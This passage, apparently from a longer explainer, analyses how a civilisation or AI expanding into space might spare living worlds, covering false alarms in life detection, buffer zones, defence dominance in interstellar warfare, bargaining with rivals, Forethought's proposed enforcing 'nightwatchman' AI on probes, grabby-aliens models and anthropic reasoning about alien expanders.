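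Sending scouts ahead works only if the settlers don't wait for them. If settlers stayed at home until a scout reported back, reaching a distant target at 0.99c would take three times as long. Scouts would also be hard to supply in large numbers. If they aren't allowed to build anything until they have ruled out life, they can't copy themselves on the way, so settled systems have to make them all. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* simulates a fleet of 200 probes, each carrying eight smaller ones, and concludes that self-replicating probes would explore the galaxy much faster.

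### False alarms

A survey might also detect life by mistake. Suppose one star in 10,000 has life and a test wrongly reports life around 1% of lifeless stars. The expander would then protect about a hundred lifeless systems for every living one. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how accurate such a test would be.

With long-range probes, mistakes like these affect only the later use of matter. They would raise the excluded share from 0.01% to about 1% if the expander protected single systems, and from 0.17% to about 16% with 10-light-year buffers. With 100-light-year buffers, they would exclude practically every star. A second, independent test with the same error rate would remove 99% of the false alarms, and the expander could run it long after the frontier had passed.

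When expansion proceeds in short hops, each lifeless system mistaken for a living one also leaves one fewer system to expand from. At a range of 10 light years, a 1% rate of such errors slows the frontier by about 2%, far more than sparing the systems that do have life would.

### Refuelling stops and lost industry

Long-range expanders also use stepping stones, but each one is a whole galaxy where a probe stops to build a new launcher. These stops extend the range of slow probes far more than that of fast ones.

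Protecting individual stars leaves these stops available, because one free system in each galaxy is enough. They could disappear only if the expander spared every galaxy that contained any life. If 20 billion galaxies fill the affectable universe evenly, about 160,000 of them lie within 330 million light years of any point. Under the 0.88 rule, an average of fewer than four usable galaxies within range is enough, so long hops would remain possible unless more than 99.99% of galaxies were off limits. That many could be off limits, because a large galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and if even one star in a billion had life, nearly every large galaxy would contain some.

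Protected systems also supply no energy or probes to the frontier. If an expander following Armstrong and Sandberg's 2.3-hour plan for launching antimatter probes had 1% less power, the launch would take 83 seconds longer. With 81% less power, it would take about 12 hours, which is still tiny compared with the travel time between any two galaxies.

Lost industry matters more if rivals compete by sending extra probes. If each side wins territory in proportion to the number of probes it sends, a side with 1% less industry than its rival gets 49.7% of the contested territory instead of half. A side that has given up 81% of its stars gets 16%. Its probes still fly as fast, but fewer of them arrive first because it sends fewer.

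### When restraint makes an expander fall behind

If probes travel in short hops, an expander that spares even a small fraction of stars could lose most of a galaxy to a rival, because sparing them slows its frontier and a faster frontier eventually surrounds a slower one. Suppose two rivals start 10 light years apart with the 10-light-year probes in the table above. If one spares 1% of systems, the other surrounds it at about 500 light years. If it spares only one system in 10,000, it is surrounded at about 50,000 light years, half the width of the Milky Way.

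Longer hops quickly reduce the speed penalty. For a rough estimate, suppose each colony aims at the usable star that lies farthest ahead within range. Sparing a small fraction q of the stars then slows the frontier by about

q/(4√η)

where η is the density of stepping stones with nothing protected. This is a geometrical approximation, not a published result, and it works only when η is large. For an expander that spares 1% of stars, the penalty is about 0.06% at a range of 20 light years, so a neighbour 10 light years away would surround it at about 17,000 light years. At a range of 100 light years, the penalty is 0.005% and the distance is 190,000 light years, farther than the galaxy is wide.

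The restrained side could also make up for the missing stars with slightly better probes. Because η depends on the cube of the range, a probe that flew 10.03 light years instead of 10 would offset the loss of 1% of the systems. This would close the gap only if the rival couldn't make the same improvement, or if its probes already flew so far that having more systems within range hardly helped.

Between galaxies, an expander loses almost no speed if it lets its probes fly through protected space and checks for life while it builds, but it falls behind if it stops to check before building. With stops 330 million light years apart, a one-year pause at each would be about five times as long as the longest pause it could take without falling behind a neighbour 10 light years away.

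## Could rivals take what a restrained expander holds or leaves alone?

An expander that matches its rivals' speed can still lose territory later if a rival moves into a system the expander spared. The expander could lose much more than the spared matter, because the rival could use the system as a base to attack neighbouring systems. Guards could prevent this, but they also require matter. How much they require depends on whether space has defence dominance, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it.

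### An unused system as a base

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that the companies, armies or governments in charge of a friendly AI might not let it settle space, and that it might then be unable to stop a hostile AI that did. One reader replied that defenders on Earth could wreck a half-built structure in space with a projectile, for a small fraction of the structure's cost. That would work only if they noticed the construction in time and were close enough to act.

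In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines take 31 years to dismantle Mercury, which gives a rough deadline for stopping an intruder. News of a landing has to reach the nearest guard at the speed of light, and the response has to travel back at nearly that speed, so a guard can interrupt the work only from within about 15 light years. If an expander left a buffer of 100 light years around a living world and guarded only the edge, its response would reach the middle after about 200 years. By then the intruder could have had much of a star's power for well over a century.

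Putting lookouts inside the buffer would take very little matter. One 500-ton machine for each of the buffer's 17,000 stars would together have the mass of an asteroid about 200 metres across. One such machine for each of 10¹⁸ living worlds would together have less than a tenth of the Earth's mass.

Lookouts might deal with a probe weighing a few kilograms, but a fleet would require stronger guards. Suppose an attacker has to spend k times as much as the guards to win. To make the attack unprofitable, the guards must use at least 1/k as much matter as they protect. If the excluded share is x, guards then take up

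x / [k(1 − x)]

of the matter that the expander does use. This is a simple model rather than a published result, and it assumes a rival that weighs gains against losses.

| Attacker's spending needed per unit of guards (k) | Share of used matter spent on guards if 0.01% is off limits | The same if 81% is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | More than the expander has |
| 10 | 0.001% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.4% |
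| 1 million | 0.00000001% | 0.0004% |

An expander that spares only living systems has enough resources to guard them even if defence has no advantage. If it also spares wide buffers around them, it has enough only if defence has a large advantage (a large k).

### A war between two galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that k is large between galaxies, although he gives no figure. He imagines a war between two evenly matched civilisations, one controlling all the energy of the Milky Way and the other all the energy of Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Both have every technology that known physics allows, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge, who notes that he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details, considers attacks with lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

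A laser strike gives no warning, because no signal can reach the target before the beam does. Millidge supposes that collectors around many stars could together aim 10³⁵ watts at a spot a few hundred kilometres across. Breaking the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10³² joules, and the beam would deliver that much energy in about a thousandth of a second. Millidge gives a time of 10 microseconds, but that would need 10³⁷ watts, roughly the output of all the stars in the Milky Way.

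The difficulty is aiming the beam. Attackers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to be hit after those 5 million years. But if a free-floating habitat changes its speed by just one metre per second, it could end up anywhere within about 1,000 Earth–Sun distances of its predicted position. Covering that area would take about 600 trillion beam spots, each the size of a planet.

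Millidge's second weapon is a projectile moving at 0.9c or more, which needs no warhead because its kinetic energy does the damage. It can look for targets as it approaches and steer towards them. However, it arrives after the light from its own launch, so the defender may see it coming. If the defender spots it at distance L, the time left when that light arrives is

L(1/v − 1/c)

| Speed of projectile | Warning if seen at launch, 2.5 million light years away | If seen 1,000 light years away | If seen 1 light year away |
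|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 278,000 years | 111 years | 41 days |
| 0.99c | 25,000 years | 10 years | 3.7 days |
| 0.9999c | 250 years | 5 weeks | 53 minutes |
| γ = 29,000 | 13 hours | 19 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

Rob Wiblin, who presents Millidge's argument in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a speed of 0.9c and gets up to 250,000 years of warning. Much faster projectiles would remove most of that warning time, if they could survive collisions with dust.

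A defender can use lasers to burn away some of a projectile's surface, blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, without having to destroy it. The projectile will then probably fly through the galaxy without hitting anything. Wiblin considers this the main source of the defender's advantage, since sending light a short way takes far less energy than sending mass between galaxies.

Invasion ships are the least promising of the three. They have to carry fuel to slow down, and their exhaust points towards the defenders as they brake. Millidge expects a large fleet to spend thousands of years braking in full view. The surviving ships would then face a civilisation with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of light years away. He thinks invaders would be useful only late in a war, when small self-replicating probes might slip into damaged regions and build up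 forces there.

To survive the early bombardment, a civilisation would have to avoid gathering around stars. It could extract their hydrogen and distribute it among billions of habitats that move at random and keep many backups. Attacking it would then be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The drawback, even in peacetime, is that minds spread over large distances think more slowly than compact ones.

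Millidge concludes that conquest would use up more resources than it gained, so most galaxies would stay with whoever settled them first. He argues that even a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by keeping to its own territory. He allows for exceptions, such as an attacker that hates its neighbour or a young civilisation that has not yet spread out.

### Checking the beam

Light spreads out as it travels, which limits how well any mirror can focus it. The radius of the spot it makes is

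r = 1.22 λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror. To put a spot the size of the Earth on a target 2.5 million light years away, a mirror would have to be 2.3 million kilometres wide for green light and 3.2 million for red. That is about twice the width of the Sun. A spot 300 kilometres in radius would need a mirror about 48 million kilometres wide.

Millidge describes mirrors thousands of kilometres across, which are much too small. A 1,000-kilometre mirror would make a spot 14 million kilometres in radius. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out this problem but overestimates the mirror size. Its figure of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres is at least 2,000 times the width needed to focus visible light to a 300-kilometre spot.

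The critique also objects that signals between mirrors scattered across a galaxy would take too long for them to coordinate as a single mirror during a battle. But the mirrors could all hit the same planet if their target and timing were set in advance. About 260 million stars like the Sun together give off 10³⁵ watts, and each would have its own three-million-kilometre mirror. Every mirror would have to withstand light about as intense as at the Sun's surface. Building them would be an enormous project, but diffraction alone doesn't protect a planet from an attacker with a whole galaxy's resources.

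### Saturation, stealth and unknown technology

One viewer of Wiblin's video suggested that an attacker could send more projectiles than the defenders could handle. A similar objection in the critique is that Millidge reaches his conclusion partly by assuming that the two sides are equal. A civilisation with a billion-year lead might have so much more energy that it could win even at a terrible exchange rate.

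Whether saturation works depends heavily on how early the defenders see the attack. The critique considers a billion-kilogram projectile approaching at 0.9c and first seen one light hour away. It estimates that pushing the projectile 100 kilometres off course would take about 10²⁰ joules and presents this as a serious burden for the defender, but the projectile's kinetic energy is about a million times greater.

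The critique's figure needs correcting because it assumes the defender has more than an hour to push the projectile. When the first light from the projectile arrives, impact is less than seven minutes away, and the defender's laser beam can't reach the projectile until about three and a half minutes before impact. The push then has to be 19 times stronger. It would still take only about one part in 60,000 of the projectile's energy, but the defender has to supply it all within those few minutes.

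On these assumptions, all the light of one Sun-like star could deflect about 40 million projectiles at once. An attacker could launch that many with about five months of a similar star's output, so it could easily overwhelm the defense. If the defender saw the projectiles a light year away, it would have more time to deflect them and could push more gently, and overwhelming it would take about 30 million years of a star's output. These rough figures ignore projectiles steering back on course, but they show why a defender would want sensors far out in space.

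Small probes would be harder to detect than fleets. A 5-kilogram antimatter probe that took 1,000 years to stop from 0.99c would give off about 100 megawatts on average, no more than a small power station. Sensors spread throughout a galaxy might detect that, but a protected region with few machines might not. Spared systems would then provide the kind of niche that Millidge's late-war probes need.

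Nobody can calculate the effect of unknown technology. A second viewer compared the analysis to early ideas about aircraft, which people imagined as stable boats in the sky. The viewer who suggested saturation attacks also pointed out that if wormholes were possible, an invader could bring one end along and immediately receive reinforcements through it.

Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defence, and their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, a locust, which would enjoy building weapons, could force everyone near it into an arms race.

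A commenter on his talk put the chance that defence is dominant, so that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them, at about 80%. On that view, leaving locusts completely unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's value, if every world without defence dominance counts as a total loss. The commenter relied on intuition, not calculation, and mentioned a major counterargument, that the most efficient large structures may be too bulky to dodge. The commenter also set aside vacuum decay, which they thought had about a 40% chance of being possible.

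The distance between the two sides matters more than any single estimate. At 10 light years, a mirror 9 kilometres wide could focus green light on a spot the size of the Earth. If a habitat changed its speed by a metre per second, it would be at most 630,000 kilometres from its old position when a beam aimed there arrived, so the attacker would need only about 10,000 such spots to cover everywhere it could be. Millidge therefore finds attack and defence much more evenly balanced within a galaxy, and expects short wars where two settlers arrive at about the same time.

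### Living worlds as targets

A forest or an ocean can't scatter among moving habitats as a civilisation can, so protecting one means defending its planet. *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), an earlier essay by Millidge, calls planets a "deathtrap" because they are visible, follow regular orbits and can't move out of the way. In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern also doubts that anyone could defend a planet. An attacker could launch a large asteroid at high speed, and blowing it up would leave the same mass heading for the planet. The asteroid could also carry lasers, which would only have to hold off the defenders until impact.

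Defence dominance therefore protects an expander's hold on a spared system much better than it protects the life there. A rival that shattered the inhabited planet would not gain its matter, since any guards nearby would still hold the system. But the rival could gain a lot by threatening to shatter it.

Guards could make a planet harder to hit from another galaxy by moving its star. If mirrors sent 1% of the Sun's light in one direction, the recoil would shift the solar system by about 500 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 5 million years, roughly the time light takes to travel to Andromeda and back. Attackers there wouldn't know which way to aim. For an attacker 10 light years away, the round trip is only 20 years, and the same push would move the Sun about a kilometre in that time. Spared worlds would therefore be most exposed to close neighbours, and guards would have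 to prevent hostile bases nearby because they couldn't stop a beam once it was fired.

An expander could also hide copies of what lives on each world, such as genomes, seeds or recorded minds. This might preserve species, but it wouldn't protect the individual animals or people on the planet.

### Scorched earth

Sandberg expects little conquest because defenders could burn what they hold before losing it, whoever was winning the war. If a defender would destroy a share s of a prize worth M, an invader that spends C on the attack finishes with

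(1 − s)M − C

which is a loss whenever s is close to 1. The threat is believable between two paperclip maximisers, because a defender that is about to lose everything gives up nothing by burning it first.

Destruction also takes time. Earlier estimates suggested that small black holes might consume a star in a few thousand years, if anyone can build them. A defender who saw an invasion leave Andromeda at 0.99c would have 25,000 years before it arrived. The defender would have only 37 days if the fleet left from 10 light years away at the same speed, so it would need to have the means of destruction in place beforehand.

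An expander protecting a living world can't use this deterrent there. Burning the star would kill everything the expander wanted to save, and a rival that understood the expander's values would know the threat was a bluff. The expander could burn the system's lifeless planets and asteroids instead, but the rival would still get the star, which holds nearly all the mass. The expander could make its threat to burn the star credible by installing a machine to carry it out automatically, but then one false alarm could destroy the living world. It would do better to threaten retaliation against the rival's territory.

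Retaliation requires knowing whom to blame. *Colder Wars* points out that an attacker could strike with an icy body taken from the outskirts of the victim's own system or a third party's, so the debris wouldn't identify the culprit. Gwern therefore expects mutually assured destruction to fail in space, although the threat of certain retaliation deterred nuclear attacks during the Cold War. A network of sensors that had already tracked every large body would make it harder to hide the attacker's identity this way.

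### Bargains and threats

Two agents that want to keep their resources both lose by fighting, so both could gain from a deal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser values living worlds only for their metal. A restrained expander could give it one lifeless system for every living one the maximiser left alone. If one star in 10,000 had life, this would raise the expander's loss from 0.01% of its stars to about 0.02%. If the expander also left a 100-light-year buffer around each living system, it couldn't offer the same deal, because it would have given up 81% of its stars and have only 19% left to trade.

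Locusts would only use up any resources offered to them in a deal, and Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard. An expander can only outfight locusts, keep them out or prevent anyone from building them.

Even willing partners may struggle to enforce a deal. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives an example in which Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources to create as much happiness as possible, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl in return. The two kinds of computing would probably look the same from a distance. Even if Earl found out that Andy had cheated, he would find out about two million years late, and Andy would have kept the benefits in the meantime.

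Wei Dai argues that parties willing to risk ruin gain leverage over more cautious ones. Suppose two sides each hold half of a region. One demands half of the other's share and threatens a war that might destroy everything. If the threatened side values resources in proportion to their amount, it should refuse as long as the chance of ruin is below 50%. If the value it places on them grows with the square root of the amount, it should give in once the chance reaches 29%.

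John Nash's standard model of bargaining leads to a similar result. Suppose value grows as Rᵃ for one side and Rᵇ for the other, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first side's share is then

a / (a + b)

so a side whose value rises in proportion to resources gets two-thirds against one whose value grows as the square root. An expander whose goals level off gives up little by sparing living worlds, but for the same reason it has a weak position against a rival that threatens ruin. It could strengthen that position by committing in advance never to give in, though two sides that both did this could end up destroying everything.

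### An enforcing AI on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to prevent violations on the spot, because punishment would come millions of years too late. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Forethought developed the idea from a sentence in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario describing how the AI Futures Project thinks governments should handle superintelligence. The supplement suggests putting such an AI on every colonising probe so that a colony can't seize resources belonging to others.

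The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It would monitor industry and any new superintelligences, and would stop probes from leaving unless they carried a copy of it and obeyed any agreed limits on racing. It would also prevent people from creating suffering on a vast scale or building anything that could destroy the universe. Earl and Andy could ask their local nightwatchmen to enforce their contract. Beyond this, colonies would govern themselves.

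A restrained expander could add a rule against settling living worlds to the same code. A probe sent to settle one illegally would then have trouble leaving its home system, so the expander would need far fewer guards at the destination. The added software would barely slow the probes, but each colony would also need enough equipment to keep its nightwatchman in control.

Forethought acknowledges that a bad code could last forever, preventing moral progress if it was too strict or letting dangerous actors find loopholes if it was too loose. Legitimate authorities could send updates, but any sent too late would never reach the outermost settlements. It also acknowledges that working out the code first would delay the launch, which matters mainly if a rival is nearby.

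If every nightwatchman had the same design, a single bug could affect every colony. Using different designs spreads the risk but makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. One design used everywhere has a 1% chance of losing control of every colony. With ten designs, each watching a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%, although the expected share of colonies affected is still 1%. Several designs are therefore safer if failures stay local, but one is safer if any rogue colony could destroy the universe.

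Surveillance might have to cover every large factory in every star system. Forethought accepts that some people would consider such a future less worthwhile. It suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had put galaxies out of each other's reach. A disaster in one galaxy couldn't then spread to the others, but nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering within it. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

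The rules are also controversial. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent property rights over galaxies, with some people buying up others' shares. The supplement acknowledges that even a superintelligence might need a lot of thought to define some of the prohibited acts precisely. A nightwatchman would also have no control over probes that left before the rules existed or came from a civilisation that had never agreed to them.

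## What changes if alien civilisations are expanding too?

The calculations for a lone expander assume that every galaxy it never reaches stays empty. If other civilisations have launched probes from distant galaxies, an expander from Earth will eventually meet them, and they will claim the galaxies it was too slow or too late to reach. How much this matters depends on how far away the others started and what they do with the galaxies they claim.

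### Bubbles that grow until they meet

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treats expanders much like bubbles in water coming to the boil. They appear at random places and times, grow in all directions at a constant speed, and stop where they meet. The main parameters are the rate α at which expanders appear, their speed v, and the delay T between the arrival of the first probes and the full use of the matter there. If T is zero, the share of space that is still free today is

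exp(−αv³s)

where s depends only on how the universe has expanded and on when planets old enough for intelligent life appeared. Because speed enters as a cube, expanders that are ten times slower but a thousand times more common fill space just as quickly.

Nobody can measure α, so Olson tries values across five orders of magnitude. In one example, which he doesn't present as the most likely, expanders travel at half the speed of light and take 100 million years to put matter to use, and one expander appears every billion years in each cube of space about 4.6 billion light years wide. Expanders would then already hold 88% of the universe. A newcomer starting today would end up with about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster on average, which is about one part in 65,000 of the volume that light could reach. A very early starter would get several hundred times as much.

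### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) fit a simpler model to data in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call an expanding civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at the same speed as the others, visibly changes the space it holds, and lasts until another displaces it.

The argument for grabby aliens starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. Suppose intelligent life requires several "hard steps", each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n steps by time t grows as tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Over 99% of civilisations should then appear after today, unless there are fewer than three steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion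 years. Grabby aliens would explain why we appeared so early, because once they have filled space, no empty region is left for a new civilisation to appear in.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the three parameters of their model as follows:

- **The number of hard steps** comes from Earth's history. If the steps divide a habitable period of about 5.4 billion years evenly, the 1.1 billion years that remain suggest about four steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life began suggest about twelve. After some corrections, they use six as a cautious middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.
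- **The appearance rate** comes from today's date, on the assumption that humanity's date is a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.
- **The speed** comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would cover large, obvious patches of it, so speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence badly.

In the grabby aliens model, expanding civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light and now hold 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If advanced life requires six hard steps (unlikely evolutionary transitions) and civilisations expand at 0.5c, the middle half of the simulated waits runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 billion for twelve steps and 0.75c.

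### How far away is the border?

Sandberg asks how far an expander should plan to go if other civilisations appear at a rate λ per unit of spacetime. He finds that settled regions start to overlap at a distance proportional to λ^(−1/3). Regions much closer than this are probably unclaimed but contain little in total, and other civilisations have probably taken anything much farther away. If an expander doesn't know λ even to the nearest power of ten, his method gives equal priority to each doubling of distance.

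The exponent of −1/3 applies when λ is the number of civilisations per unit of volume, because the typical distance between neighbours placed at random in three dimensions is about 0.55 λ^(−1/3). If λ is instead a rate per unit of volume and time, and expanders travel at close to light speed, the units require an exponent of −1/4. Making civilisations a thousand times more common then brings the border about six times closer, instead of ten.

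If civilisations are sparse enough, cosmic expansion separates them before they can meet. Sandberg puts the limit at a density of (4π/3)/d³, where d is the greatest distance an expander can reach, but at that density about 18 other civilisations would still be within reach. An expander would expect only one within reach at a density of 3/(4πd³), or one civilisation per 20 billion galaxies. Even this density doesn't rule out a meeting, because two expanders that launch today at nearly light speed can each cover 16.5 billion light years and meet in the middle. To expect fewer than one such meeting, civilisations would have to be rarer than one per 160 billion galaxies.

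### The cost of a slower or later start

Suppose rivals start at random points, n of them per unit of volume, and all launch on the same day. An expander whose frontier is slower by a fraction ε gets a galaxy at distance r only if no rival starts within r/(1 − ε) of that galaxy. Adding up the chances over all of space gives an average territory of

(1 − ε)³/n

so a frontier that is 1% slower loses about 3% of its territory. This is the same percentage a lone expander loses. Olson's equations also give the cube of speed when rivals start at different dates.

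Delay is more expensive with rivals than without them. An expander that launches d years late loses a fraction of about

2.4 × d/D

where D is the average distance to the nearest rival's home in light years. Each year of delay moves every border half a light year closer to home. Both formulas are elementary geometry, not published results. They assume static space and rivals that move at nearly light speed. The first two rows of the table use the distances implied by Hanson and colleagues' range for galaxies per civilisation.

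| Average distance to the nearest rival | Lost if the frontier is 1% slower | Lost to a one-year delay | Lost to a million-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million light years | 3% | 12 parts in a billion | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion light years | 3% | 1.7 parts in a billion | 0.17% |
| No rival within reach | 3% | 0.2 parts in a billion | 0.02% |

Another civilisation settles the lost galaxies in the first two rows, but they stay empty in the last. A pause of a few centuries still loses almost nothing in any row, because alien rivals are much farther away than a neighbour 10 light years from the Sun.

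Expanders can also lose territory by delaying after they land. Olson compares expanders that travel at 0.52c and take 100 million years to put matter to use with others that travel at 0.5c and take only 10 million. The faster kind ends up with more if it starts early, while space is mostly free, but the kind with the shorter delay does better if it starts late, when space is crowded. The delay matters because Olson counts territory as taken only once its matter is in use. An expander whose probes landed and waited for orders would lose much less if those probes could hold what they had claimed.

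### Reasoning from our own existence

Estimates of how many expanders exist rely on the fact that we are here and see an empty sky, and philosophers disagree about how to use such facts. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in our situation it implies. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) favours a hypothesis according to how typical our situation would be among some chosen group of observers, regardless of the group's size.

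Under SIA, civilisations should be common, but not so common that expanders leave no empty space for us. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson shows that this balance gives a 1 − v³ chance that at least one expander is visible from Earth, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. The chance is 87.5% at 0.5c, but only 3% at 0.99c. A visible expander must have started close enough for its light to have reached us, but too far away for its probes to have arrived. Few places meet both conditions when probes travel nearly as fast as light.

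Even if a complete survey found no alien civilisations, the self-indication assumption (SIA) would still predict a crowded future. By Olson's formula, expanders would eventually leave about 5% of space untouched if they moved at 0.5c, and about 86% if they moved at 0.1c. Olson considers the use of SIA the weakest part of the argument.

Olson and Ord (2021) argue in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* that the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours slow expansion, because slow expanders leave more room for civilisations like ours. SIA divides the prior probability of each top speed by the cube of that speed, so someone who began with even odds between 0.1c and 0.9c should become 99.9% confident of the lower one. It also lowers the chance that a civilisation at our stage ever expands. If a survey certain to find every visible expander found none, it would completely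 cancel the shift towards lower speeds, but not the shift against expanding at all. Olson and Ord don't estimate how close existing astronomical data come to such a survey. They also propose a test that could come sooner, which is whether fast spacecraft look more and more practical. If they do, that counts against Olson and Ord's use of SIA.

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) compares several anthropic theories in a more detailed simulation. With SIA, many grabby civilisations almost certainly lie within the region that light from Earth can still reach. With SSA, there is about an 85% chance that none do, contrary to what Hanson and colleagues found. The SSA result reverses if planets around small, long-lived red stars can support advanced life. Humans would then have appeared surprisingly early, which could be explained by expanding civilisations leaving no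 room for later ones to appear. In the simulated world that best fits our observations, a civilisation from Earth would control only about 0.1% of the region its light could reach.

Cook also thinks Hanson and colleagues are wrong to compare Earth with planets that stay habitable for equally long when they count hard steps, but compare us with all civilisations when they judge how early we are. After Hanson replied, Cook stood by this objection but accepted that the difficulty of particular evolutionary steps could be a separate reason to expect many hard steps. He also called his own prior on the number of hard steps naive.

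### Expanders that use every world and expanders that spare life

Later civilisations could evolve inside the territory of an expander that spares living worlds, but not where an expander takes apart every planet it reaches. This makes it hard to learn from our own survival which kind of expander is more common.

Suppose expanders travel at nearly light speed and already hold 45% of space, the middle of Hanson and colleagues' estimated range. The table shows what happens to 100 planets where a civilisation would have arisen by now if nobody interfered. The calculation is simple and does not come from their paper.

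| What the expanders do | Civilisations that arise | Those that see an empty sky | Share that see an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every world | 55 | 55 | 100% |
| Spare living worlds and work openly around them | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Spare living worlds and stay hidden | 100 | 100 | 100% |

SIA weights hypotheses by the number of civilisations that see what we see. It therefore gives equal weight to expanders that use every world and those that spare life openly, and favours hidden sparers over either by 1.8 to 1. SSA, applied to all civilisations at our stage, weights hypotheses by the share in the last column. It gives equal weight to expanders that use every world and hidden sparers, and favours either over open sparers by 1.8 to 1.

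These ratios grow as expanders fill more of space. If expanders filled 88% of it, as in Olson's example, both ratios would be about 8 to 1. The ratios also assume that expanders are equally common in every row, but nobody knows whether they are. Neither assumption lets us infer from our survival that expanders usually spare life, because nobody survives to be counted on the planets where they don't.

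The shift towards slow speeds that Olson and Ord describe also depends on expanders preventing new civilisations from arising. If expanders spared living worlds and stayed hidden, the number of civilisations in our position would not depend on how fast or common the expanders were. SIA would then give no reason to expect a low top speed or a low chance of reaching the stars.

The lack of visible alien activity is good evidence against civilisations that expand slowly and openly, whether or not they spare life. It is also evidence that no civilisation has spared Earth while openly using the stars around it. Cook cites a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. The survey does not rule out civilisations that use less, or fast expanders whose light has not yet reached us.

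It is even less informative about expanders that hide. Hanson and colleagues exclude them by definition, since a grabby civilisation visibly changes its territory and anyone born inside would notice. Vinding (2024), in *Silent cosmic rulers*, proposes "quiet expansionist aliens" as an alternative, and Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) allows for expanders that are present but not observable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines could spread without harvesting whole galaxies' energy, so an empty sky is evidence only against conspicuous expanders. It recommends searching for weak signals and for artefacts in the solar system, for example in detailed images of the Moon. Hanson and colleagues suggest that if expanders change their territory only subtly, astronomers might find its borders as long circular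 arcs across the sky.

### Who would take our share?

Maxime Riché estimates in *Other civilizations would recover 84 of our cosmic resources* (2025) that if no civilisation from Earth ever settled space, alien civilisations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources one from Earth would have held. His conservative figure of 64% comes from a 2019 estimate that a civilisation from Earth would get about 5% of the reachable universe, and that nobody else would ever use 36% of that share.

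Both figures depend on which decision theory we use. In a large enough universe, exact copies of us may face the same decisions. Evidential decision theory treats our choice as evidence of what the copies choose, so worlds with more copies carry more weight. Those tend to be worlds where civilisations are common and others would settle the galaxies we left unclaimed. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of our own choice. It gives most weight to worlds where we are alone and have the most to gain, and where galaxies we left unclaimed would mostly stay empty.

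Riché lists reasons why the figures might be too high or too low. Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so another species might evolve and settle space after us, which would leave less unclaimed. But resources may decay before distant civilisations reach them, so those civilisations would recover less of the resources' value.

If others take a share s of what we would have settled, and get k times as much value from each galaxy as we would, then staying home loses

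1 − s × k

of the value of our share. This is simple arithmetic, and k can be negative if others fill their galaxies with suffering.

| Value others create per galaxy, compared with ours (k) | Value lost if others take 84% | Value lost if others take 64% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 16% | 36% |
| Half | 58% | 68% |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Half as much, but negative | 142% | 132% |

The same reasoning applies to an aligned superintelligence that expands too slowly. If its frontier is 1% slower and rivals take the 3% it loses, the net loss is 3% × (1 − k), where k is how good the rivals' values are relative to its own. The net loss is 1.5% if their values are half as good, zero if they are equally good, and the full 3% if the rival is a locust.

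An unaligned superintelligence that expanded from Earth could do more harm than one that stayed, because it would take galaxies that better civilisations might have used. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to Riché's series, therefore suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space, which people could remove later if the AI proved willing to accept correction. If Riché's 84% figure is right and the aliens' values are as good as ours, preventing the expansion of an AI that would create nothing of value would save 84% of the value of our share of space.

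Nobody has a good estimate of k. The introduction to the series starts by assuming that humanity is not special, which would put k near 1, and then lists arguments for a higher or lower value. Our own descendants are more likely than aliens to share our particular values, and humans seem unusually compassionate among Earth's animals. But expanding civilisations might have to cooperate to reach the stars, which could make their values more alike, and a civilisation descended from humans might create more of what we recognise as suffering. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that settlement by aliens or uncontrolled AI may well be worse than settlement by our descendants.

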